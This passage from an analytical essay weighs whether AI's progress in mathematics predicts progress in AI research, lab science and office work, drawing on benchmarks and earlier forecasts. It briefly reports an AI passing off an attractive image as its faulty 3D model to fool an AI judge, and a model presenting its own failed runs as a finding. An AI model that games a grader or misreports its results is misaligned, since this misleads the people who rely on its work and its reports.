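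This result counts against the maths analogy more than any other, because the models had a clear metric, a strong baseline and freedom to try what they liked. But it covers only one problem. OpenAI's system solved under 10% of the maths problems it attempted for the October release, so a test on any one of those would probably have ended in failure too. Epoch AI also chose a method that people had already found to work, just as news reports about maths mostly cover the problems that AI solved. Testing AI on fifty recent methods would show whether it can match a useful few or none. Each attempt costs thousands of dollars, so even a 5% success rate could be a bargain for a large AI company.

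*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on research with no fixed metric. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, was given the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model access, and GPUs for experiments. The unpublished papers' authors then reviewed the agent's papers as conference submissions. The agent did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

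The agent proposed research directions close to those the authors had taken, so its ideas were not the main problem. It abandoned these directions after testing them on small datasets it had made up or picked by hand. In both projects it gave up its most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed its approach. It also received fairly good criticism from other AI tools, which reviewed its drafts dozens of times, never recommended acceptance and found many of the faults the authors later found. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats.

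In maths, a model usually looks for another proof after a failed check. Here the agent kept the failed result and described it more cautiously. This suggests that a reliable grader isn't enough unless the model also responds appropriately to a bad grade, although training on such reviews might teach it to do so.

The small budget doesn't explain the failure either. The whole budget was less than half of what a heavy AI user at OpenAI spends in a day, but the agent left more than half of it unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software failed in much the same ways. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach, but Kirgis and colleagues judge the papers too poor for this to have changed the outcome.

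Patel could reply that the study tested the wrong skill. A conference paper, like a good mathematics paper, has to establish something and explain why it matters, whereas an AI company may need only a training recipe that lowers the loss. This objection has some merit, but companies also have to decide which small experiments are worth repeating at full scale. The agent was bad at that kind of decision because it treated weak tests as conclusive and stopped too early.

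When researchers define the goal in advance, AI does much better. Kirgis and colleagues list several earlier experiments in which agents beat people, including one that sped up the training of a small language model. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result in safety research. AI agents at Anthropic worked on ten faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which people had already found and worked out how to measure. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is the closest equivalent in AI research to solving a stated conjecture, and it supports Patel's claim that persistence produces results where progress is measurable.

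Choosing what to work on is a different skill, and *TASTE* (2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests one part of it. Models read 92 pairs of safety research proposals and pick the better one in each. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Tossing a coin for each pair would match the model's score about one time in 25. Sarah Wang reran the test in November, and two newer models scored near chance, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Maths and coding scores rose steeply over the same months, so this kind of judgement doesn't seem to improve automatically as models get better at verifiable tasks.

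Poor judgement also makes the shortage of chips worse. If only one idea in ten works, a researcher who can pick out the best three needs far fewer experiments than one who has to test all ten. An AI that can't tell good proposals from bad ones has to make up for it with computing power, and a failed large training run uses far more of that than a failed proof. *TASTE* covers only written proposals about safety, however, and a model might be better at choosing between two changes to a training recipe.

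### Forecasts of automated AI research

Five days after METR's assessment appeared, the AI Futures Project made its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when there will be a Superhuman AI Researcher, which roughly means AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Before the update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

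In August some of the same forecasters had barely changed their dates. Their favourite method then, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) set out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, extrapolated how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtracted one from the speedup, so that no help counts as zero, and estimated how long the remainder takes to double. On that measure, going from twice as fast to three times as fast is one doubling, and the next takes programmers to five times. The November update uses a wider set of methods:

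| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line trend in research taste, the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in how much each extra ECI point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much staff say AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

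These five methods extrapolate from AI research itself rather than from the dates of maths milestones, so they don't have to assume that the two fields are alike. But the dates they forecast agree partly because the methods share evidence, which makes the agreement much less reassuring than it would be if the methods were independent. Most of them rely on data from Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues name METR's assessment as their biggest single reason for changing their minds.

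The most important input is the 1.7-fold speedup from AI. METR's figures roughly imply this, since 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 is about 0.7. If AI's share of the acceleration is 44%, as in the rough calculation from Tadepalli's equation, the speedup from AI falls to 1.4. With METR's estimate that includes other companies' models, it is about 1.3 even if AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Under Kokotajlo's model, a speedup of 1.7 or more by November had less than a 4% chance, which is why the result forced such a large revision. A speedup of 1.3 would have been much less surprising. Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

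Other evidence also calls into question the full model's assumption about research taste. In a typical run that matches the 1.7-fold speedup, AI already had the taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the near-chance scores on *TASTE*, or with the agent that Kirgis and colleagues watched discard promising ideas after weak tests. Either those tests don't measure the kind of taste that matters inside an AI company, or AI is speeding up research in some other way, such as by running many more experiments. In the second case, the shortage of chips should slow progress sooner than the model predicts.

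Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to automate AI research fully in 2027. Erdil gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, but a median of 2040 for the full automation of work. If we treat these events as the same, the chance is about 10% a year until 2029 but only about 4% a year from then until 2040. This drop makes sense if the main uncertainty is whether AI can keep speeding up its own development without many more chips. If it can, the effects should be obvious soon. Otherwise, progress depends on slower things such as building data centres and collecting data.

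Erdil expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Beating any Steam game would come close to meeting one of Patel's measures of general ability, yet Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 13 years later.

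## Predicting laboratory science and office work from mathematics

Nearly all AI research happens on computers, a large advantage it shares with maths. Laboratory science and office work depend on things that a cleverer model can't hurry, such as the growth of cells, the course of a disease or a client's opinion, so forecasts based on maths are weakest for these fields.

AI may reason as well as the best biologists years before it matches their results, because experiments might take years to show whether an idea is right. In maths there is hardly any such delay. OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to find their Navier–Stokes proof and 17 more to check it.

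### When only part of the work gets faster

Suppose thinking takes up a share p of the time a project needs, and AI makes the thinking k times as fast. Everything else takes as long as before, so the whole project speeds up by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. As k grows, p/k shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches its limit of 1/(1 − p). Suppose a ten-year drug project consists of three years of reading, planning and analysis and seven years of experiments, trials and waiting for approval, so p is 0.3. If AI makes the thinking ten times as fast, the project takes 7.3 years. If the thinking becomes instant, the project still takes seven years, a speed-up of only about 1.4 times.

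| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 60% | 1.4 times | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 2.0 times | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Maths belongs near the bottom of the table, where almost every improvement in AI improves the results. In the top row, thinking instantly saves almost no more time than thinking ten times as fast. To predict how soon a laboratory science will speed up, a forecaster therefore needs to know how much of the work is reasoning, as well as how fast AI is improving at it.

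The equation Tadepalli used for AI research has no such ceiling because it assumes that more thinking can always make up for fewer experiments, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that it never can. Laboratory science is probably somewhere in between. Suppose the seven years in the drug project are seven year-long rounds of experiments, and better planning makes four of them unnecessary. If thinking were also instant, the project would take three years, even though no single experiment would run faster. So the ceiling of 1.4 applies only if AI helps people choose experiments faster without helping them choose better ones. It is not yet clear that AI does lead to better choices, and in AI research, models have been poor at picking the more promising of two proposals.

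For now, biologists seem to use language models mainly for the intellectual part of their work. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that biologists acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Common uses include literature reviews, writing and coding.

### Proteins, an enzyme and a drug trial

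OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Specialised biology models usually do this work, and here they still helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound to their intended targets, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026), which summarises a *Nature* news report.

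That is close to the success rate of OpenAI's system on the maths problems it tried for the October release, which was under 10%. A low rate is useful in both fields if someone can discard the failures. If each design has a separate 11% chance of binding, a laboratory that makes 20 of them has about a 90% chance of getting at least one that works. But the laboratory has to make and test all 20, whereas a failed proof uses only computing time. Binding is also an early step, because a protein can stick to its target and still fail to help a patient, or cause harm.

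Anthropic's enzyme discovery shows a sharper split between quick and slow work. In September 2026 the company said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. One person would need about ten working years to spend the same 20,000 hours searching. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does. The search was fast because other people had already collected the DNA, but finding out what the enzymes do takes new experiments.

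It is also unclear how much of the discovery was new. CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calling it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic had said that it didn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't see them. As with Navier–Stokes, the dispute makes the published hours a poor estimate of how long AI would need without help.

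Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI, is much further along. On 9 September 2026 the company gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that usually comes before approval. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, the company calls this the first such trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval in three to four years, in 2029 or 2030, if things go well.

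If AI's time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will double 9 to 12 times before then, growing at least 500-fold. That growth would hardly shorten the trial, because doctors have to wait to see how the patients' lungs change. It could greatly improve the drugs that enter trials in 2030, but those drugs would still have to go through their trials.

### Theories that took decades to confirm

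Unlike a trial, the testing of a new theory has no planned end, and the evidence can favour the worse theory for a long time. Tao gives an example from astronomy in *Terence Tao*, an episode of Patel's podcast. Copernicus put the sun at the centre, with the planets moving round it in perfect circles. His model predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's, which had the earth at the centre and had received a thousand years of corrections. An automatic grader that scored theories on accuracy would have scored Ptolemy's higher for more than sixty years after Copernicus published, until Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses.

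Aristarchus had already put the sun at the centre in the third century BC. Critics replied that the stars should then appear to shift as the earth moves, unless they were enormously far away. They are that far away, but nobody measured the shift until 1838.

The same grader could also have rewarded a coincidence. Kepler's third law, which relates the size of a planet's orbit to the time it takes to complete it, rested on only six planets. Johann Bode later popularised a rule for the planets' distances from the sun that rested on equally little data. Astronomers were excited when Uranus and then the asteroid Ceres were found where the rule predicted. But Neptune, discovered in 1846, was far from the distance the rule predicted. A proof checker does not have this problem, because a proof that passes today will still be valid in a century.

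New concepts in maths can take just as long to be recognised. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sanderson traced the idea behind group theory from Lagrange, who suspected that symmetry was the right way to study certain equations, to Galois about fifty years later. Another mathematician saw the point of Galois's notes some twenty years after that, and a recognisably modern version appeared roughly twenty years later. Lagrange had solved nothing with the idea, so there was no result to check. But Sanderson noted that physicists could tell almost at once that Einstein's general relativity was a good theory.

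Patel drew a more hopeful lesson from Kepler, who spent about twenty years trying one relationship after another, including some based on musical harmony. AI could do that tirelessly. Kepler eventually succeeded because Tycho Brahe had spent decades recording the planets' positions about ten times as precisely as anyone before, which allowed Kepler to rule out wrong guesses. Tao agreed that the data were essential, and thought that AI has made ideas almost effortless to generate, so the bottleneck is now working out which ones are good. If a laboratory can test ten ideas a year, a model that proposes a thousand mostly adds to the backlog of untested ideas.

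Patel also suggested that quick checks may matter more than how hard the ideas are. Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* 172 years after Newton's *Principia*, although natural selection seems the simpler idea. Newton could compare a calculation with the moon's orbit, while Darwin had to build a case from many small pieces of evidence about the past. If Patel is right, AI should make its first large advances in sciences that already have large, reliable datasets, even if their theory is difficult. The enzyme search fits this pattern because the databases already existed.

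### Why solving maths isn't solving physics

Frank, an astrophysicist, argues more broadly against predicting science from maths. He says maths is like chess: everything follows from formal rules, so it was always going to suit machines that apply rules step by step. Other sciences begin with experiments. Even Einstein's theories depended on years of work by people who got stable readings from physical instruments. AI can help design an experiment, but it can't anticipate what a new one will reveal. Nor can anyone derive mountains, living things or societies from axioms. People have to come across them before they can ask good questions about them.

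The point about experiments is sound and explains why AI would progress more slowly in science than in maths. The comparison with chess is less convincing. Chess programs passed the best human players in 2006, but 15 years later AI still failed at most school word problems. Formal rules were not enough to make maths easy for machines, and it looks easy only in hindsight.

Parts of physics are also very close to maths. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that during testing the new model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. A theorist can settle such a problem by working from known equations, but only observation can show whether those equations describe real black holes. Anthropic also says the model designed three working electronic devices from scratch. Engineers know the laws that govern circuits and can test a device in an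 afternoon. A forecaster could reasonably expect progress in working out the consequences of known laws to follow progress in maths fairly closely, but expect progress in discovering new laws to depend on new data.

### Simulation and automated laboratories

Someone who expects faster progress can reply that the waiting time can be shortened. Robots could run experiments 168 hours a week instead of 40. Simulations could replace some experiments, and Tao already counts simulation as a way of doing science alongside theory and experiment.

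With instant thinking, the invented drug project still takes seven years. Suppose that two of those years go on hands-on laboratory work and five on waiting for cells, animals and patients. Robots that do the hands-on work four times as fast cut the total to five and a half years. If simulations then replace half of the waiting, the project takes three years, and the overall speed-up is 3.3 times instead of 1.4. Most of this extra gain comes from the simulations, which are also the most doubtful part.

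A simulation can replace an experiment only if people have good reason to trust it, which is realistic for circuits or orbits. For a living body, the only way to earn that trust is to compare the simulation with many real patients, and regulators will want trials in people for a long time yet. Self-driving companies have used simulators for years, but the distance Tesla's cars cover between interventions still takes a year or more to double. Having ten times as many laboratories would allow ten times as many drugs to be tested, though each drug would take as long as before.

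### Paid projects on the Remote Labor Index

Office work usually involves much less waiting than laboratory science, but a computer can rarely check whether the work is good. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the most ambitious test so far, contains 240 projects, most of them past jobs bought from freelancers. Many are design work, such as 3D models, floor plans, logos and animated adverts, but the index also includes data analysis and writing. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

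The AI gets the client's brief and files. Three people compare its work with the freelancer's, and the project counts as a success if at least two of them think the AI's work meets the brief as well as the freelancer's does and that a reasonable client would accept it. The judges agreed 94% of the time, perhaps because most of the AI's work was obviously bad. About 36% of the submissions were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. One common failure was an 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes.

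| Date | Best model | Success rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | About 99 |

The figures for February and July come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, though Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1% for Fable 5. The latest point on the curve, for November, comes from Anthropic and depends on a single model. That model scored about twice as high as its nearest rivals, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Anthropic lists at about 21% each.

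Some of the rise comes from better working conditions for the AI. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first models had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July, models had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. These changes can't explain the whole rise, because Claude Opus 4.5 already had more time and software than the first models and still succeeded only about 4% of the time. In July, Fable 5 succeeded nearly twice as often as Opus 4.8 in similar conditions.

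The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human judges with an AI. It tuned the AI judge to agree with people about projects by older AI models, then used it on projects by newer ones. The AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture that was supposed to show its 3D model, but the 3D model was misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI is still bad at using 3D software.

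Training models with such a judge would encourage convincing fakes, yet the human judges' verdicts improved rapidly over the year. AI companies may have better graders they haven't described, or they may pay people to grade. Skills learned on easily checked work may also carry over to design better than the small training experiments suggested.

### Does the index follow the maths curve?

AI's score on FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems, rose from under 2% in November 2024 to about 40% in December 2025. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. Each rise took about 13 months, with office work about 11 months behind maths. GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier by about September 2026, so if that lag held, AI would saturate the Remote Labor Index around August 2027.

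But the two scores rose at very different times between those dates, though the records would look almost identical to a forecaster who saw only the first and last scores. FrontierMath scores jumped to 25% by December 2024, the month after the launch, then took a year to gain another 15 points. Progress on the Remote Labor Index was slow until early 2026 and then sped up.

Two dates also aren't enough to determine the shape of the index's own curve, because a straight line, an exponential and an S-curve can all pass through 2.5% and 41.3%. The table shows the values each curve gives for the dates in between, and when each would reach 90%.

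| Curve through the first and last scores | February 2026 | July 2026 | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 13% | 28% | Early 2028 |
| S-curve | 6% | 19% | August 2027 |
| Exponential | 5% | 16% | February 2027 |
| Actual score | 4.2% | 15.8% | Not yet |

The two scores in the middle rule out the straight line. They fit the exponential slightly better than the S-curve, but an exponential would pass 100% by about March 2027, so scores must soon fall below that curve. None of the curves accounts for how hard the remaining projects are. If some projects need a skill that models lack, progress could stall well below 90%. In July, for instance, models still couldn't transcribe music or test a game while it was running.

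Human time doesn't work as a common unit here, though such a unit would make the comparison fairer. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, and perhaps slightly better. In METR's formula this means a slope of about zero, so there is no task length at which success falls to 50%, and no time horizon to extrapolate. A forecaster therefore can't apply the doubling time from maths to this kind of work.

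The starting level is just as uncertain, because it depends on the test. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham compared the index with two other tests of office work. The best score was 4% on the index and 30% on APEX-Agents, which has tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. On GDPval, a set of mostly research and writing tasks from 44 occupations, AI matched or beat the professionals 74% of the time. The index gives the lowest figure partly because its judges have to be able to see or hear the results, so its tasks are weighted towards pictures, video and sound, which models handle less well than text.

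In all three tests, the AI gets one set of instructions and submits one set of results. Mazeika and colleagues also left out work that involves dealing with clients or co-workers, and work whose quality takes time to show, such as getting a website to rank higher in searches. Brand and Burnham expect that AI with high scores would change office jobs without replacing them. People would spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers have begun to do. Hilton predicts a lag between superhuman maths and the broad automation of whole jobs, so even a perfect score on the index wouldn't show that the lag was over.

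### Epoch's attempt to automate its own jobs

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how researchers at Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from their own organisation, including graphic design, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

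*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would hand a task over to a model only if it met all of them. The models were better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. When asked to run a small experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of their answers so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what those models could do. Fable 5.1 produced a chart that was too crowded to read easily, even though it had plenty of Epoch's charts to use as examples.

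A score of 65% can overstate how close AI is to doing the job. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with a probability of 65%, it meets all ten only about 1% of the time. At 95% per requirement it would complete 60% of the tasks, and at 99% about 90%. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows how steady improvement could leave AI's work in need of fixing for years and then lead to a quick switch to automation.

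The quick switch has not happened yet. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that led Epoch AI's capabilities index in November, and none met the standard for an employee. The result came eight days after Anthropic announced the 41.3% on freelance projects. The two results are compatible because a freelance project comes with a complete brief, while much of the work at Epoch AI is deciding what a result means or what to leave out of a chart.

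The test has 11 tasks, all from one research organisation, so it can't represent offices in general. Epoch AI also removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time, and the staff now partly automate that work. The average score covers only the remaining tasks, so it could stay below 100% for years while AI takes over more and more of the job.

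## How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have been predicting when AI will reach milestones in maths for about ten years. Most of the well-known predictions have now been settled, and nearly all of those gave dates that were too late, whereas some famous forecasts about radiology, self-driving and robotics gave dates that were too early.

| Made in | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
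| Mid-2016 | AI matches the best Putnam contestants in 33.8 years, about 2050 | A model beat the top student's score in 2025 |
| August–September 2021 | 52% on MATH in June 2025, and about 80% by 2028 | 50% in June 2022, about 95% in September 2024 |
| Early 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025: under 8% (Christiano), at least 16% (Yudkowsky) | Gold in July 2025 |
| 2022 | The same: 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Gold in July 2025 |
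| October 2024 or later | AI solves a Millennium problem in December 2035 | Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026 |
| February 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem by 2026 | The same |
| March 2025 | Odds of 3 to 1 against an AI paper of top-journal quality by March 2030 | The mathematician conceded in August 2026 |

### From the Putnam to the Riemann hypothesis

The oldest forecast in the table comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in 2016. The forecast was that AI would take 34 years to match the best students on the Putnam, a contest for North American university students. In November 2025, between nine and ten years after the survey, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student got 90.

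The researchers also expected AI to take 43.4 years, until about 2059, to routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish. AI has already proved such theorems, but the survey's milestone included "generating the theorems to prove", so AI has met only part of it.

The 2021 forecasts came from a contest with cash prizes, which Jacob Steinhardt, one of the creators of the MATH benchmark, set up with a forecasting company. The best model at the time scored 6.9% on the benchmark. The forecasters expected 12.7% in June 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, and Steinhardt noted that this trend implied about 80% by 2028. He thought the forecasters were expecting remarkably fast progress. But on the day the first forecasts came due in June 2022, a model reached 50.3%, close to what they had expected three years later. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022)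 acknowledged that progress had been much faster than predicted.

Better forecasters would probably have made the same mistake. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, and they gave only about a one in four chance that the score would be above 50% even in 2026.

The Olympiad forecasts grew out of an argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about how suddenly powerful AI would arrive. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) recorded both forecasts in advance. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of succeeding, and Yudkowsky gave it 16%. AI succeeded, so by Bayes' rule, someone who had trusted the two equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If AI had failed, the same rule would have favored Christiano by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. Christiano added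 that it would be reasonable to change one's mind much less, since neither of them had thought about the question for long.

Christiano also put the chance that AI would solve the hardest Olympiad problem by 2025 at under 4%. The gold-medal models of 2025 solved the first five problems but not the sixth, so this forecast held up.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a larger exercise from 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction). Both groups also underestimated how well AI would do on MATH and on two tests of general knowledge and reading. On average, superforecasters had assigned a 9.7% probability to the results AI achieved on these three tests and the Olympiad, and experts had assigned 24.6%.

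Mathematicians were also cautious. Around the launch of FrontierMath in late 2024, Richard Borcherds told Epoch AI that AI might overtake people at research in about ten years. Terence Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three or four years. AI disproved the unit distance conjecture about a year and a half later, although a person had posed the question.

### Litt's bet

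In March 2025 Daniel Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, an AI entrepreneur, $750 against $250 that AI would not be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics* by March 2030. At those odds Litt would expect to profit only if AI's chance of succeeding was below 25%. The AI had to work without detailed guidance and use at most $100,000 of computing per paper, and Litt would be the judge (Besiroglu 2025, *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper*).

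By February 2026, Litt expected to lose the bet, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). Litt conceded in early August, after OpenAI released ten proofs. But Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* quotes Litt as saying that AI had not yet met the terms but would very soon. The concession, which cost Litt money, was therefore a forecast.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top maths journal that year. By the summer, Cotra thought the prediction was clearly wrong, but later found the case "a bit more ambiguous" when scoring it for Planned Obsolescence (2026).

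### A scenario that got the date right

In February 2025, the writer L Rudolf L published a scenario in which AI easily wins Olympiad gold and then solves a Millennium problem by 2026. Both happened on time, but some of the details were wrong. In the scenario, Google DeepMind solves the problem by searching through possible proofs, with a few tricks specific to that area of maths, whereas OpenAI actually solved it with thousands of general-purpose agents.

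Rudolf's date was unusually early. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), a public forecasting question, has a median forecast of December 2035 from 17 forecasters, with a 26.5% chance before 2030. The question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, which adds some delay but is very unlikely to account for the whole nine-year difference.

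Even after the successes of autumn 2026, most people did not expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) calls the announcement a huge surprise. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls a dinner the evening before the announcement, where someone asked whether a proof would take AI several more years. He answered that one shouldn't be sure of such things anymore.

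### Radiologists, robotaxis and laundry

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten. People often remember this as a prediction that radiologists' jobs would be gone by 2021.

Almost ten years later, the number of radiologists was still growing. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025, 4% more than the year before. Radiologists earned an average of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. People who started training in 2016, against Hinton's advice, qualified during a shortage of radiologists.

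Hinton drew a conclusion about employment from a claim about capability. The claim was partly right. Programs can match specialists at finding particular diseases in images, but the evidence on whether they help radiologists in practice is mixed. The conclusion would not have followed even if the claim had been entirely right. Suppose a radiologist spends 40% of the day reading scans and AI makes the reading instant. By Amdahl's law, each radiologist can then handle at most 1.67 times as many patients. If doctors respond to quicker results by ordering two-thirds more scans, hospitals need as many radiologists as before.

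Translation is a similar cautionary example because AI does much more of the core task, yet demand for human translators was still growing two to three years after GPT-4. One analysis found, however, that demand would have grown faster without machine translation.

In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla didn't open a robotaxi service until 2025, and in 2026 its cars were still far less reliable than Waymo's are thought to have been when Waymo removed its safety drivers. Musk was wrong about when the cars could drive safely on their own, so slow adoption doesn't explain the error. The researchers surveyed in 2016 were more careful. They gave AI an even chance of being able to replace truck drivers by 2027, which has not yet arrived.

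But they were too optimistic about laundry. Their median forecast for a robot that folds clothes as well and as fast as a shop worker was 5.6 years, or early 2022, about five years before the date Erdil now gives.

Some forecasts about software have also predicted faster progress than occurred. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that its scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Forecasters therefore can't assume that progress will always be faster than expected, even in software, which is similar to maths in most of the ways that matter for training.

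### Why the maths dates were too late

The evidence suggests that forecasters erred mostly by failing to allow for new methods or misunderstanding what a milestone required, and less by misjudging how fast existing methods would improve.

The model that reached 50.3% on MATH wrote out its reasoning and chose the most common of many answers. Nobody had published MATH results from such a model when the 2021 contest opened. Progress on FrontierMath also surprised forecasters. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that OpenAI's o3, which was trained to reason at length, passed the median forecast for the end of 2025 a year early. Forecasts made after o3 were much higher.

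Extrapolation worked better once the new method was in place. The Epoch AI interviewer correctly expected models to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters did no better overall than a formula that continued the current trend. But such a formula only works when there is a trend to continue, and Christiano noted in 2022 that there was almost none for Olympiad problems. Nor could anyone have used a benchmark score to predict when the Riemann hypothesis would be resolved.

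Forecasters can check how often scores have jumped before, even though they can't predict which new method will arrive. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's release. The best score on MATH later rose by almost the same amount between 2021 and June 2022. A forecaster who had looked at many such histories would still have guessed too low for MATH, but would have given a much wider range.

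Litt's account of the bet shows how a forecaster can misunderstand a milestone. In 2025 the models knew far more maths than any person, yet did little good research, so Litt concluded that they lacked important abilities. Some of those abilities turned out to be easier to acquire than Litt expected, and others were unnecessary because the models' superhuman strengths made up for their absence. Litt had also imagined that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. Be Giant quotes Litt calling this "definitely not true".

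Forecasters make two errors when they assume that AI will need the same combination of skills as a person. They predict too late a date for a milestone, because they wait for skills that AI doesn't need to reach it. Once AI has reached the milestone, they infer too much from the achievement, because they assume that AI must have those skills. Hinton's forecast about radiologists is an example of the second error, since a person who reads scans expertly can usually do the rest of a radiologist's job, but a program that reads scans can't.

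### Should other forecasts move earlier?

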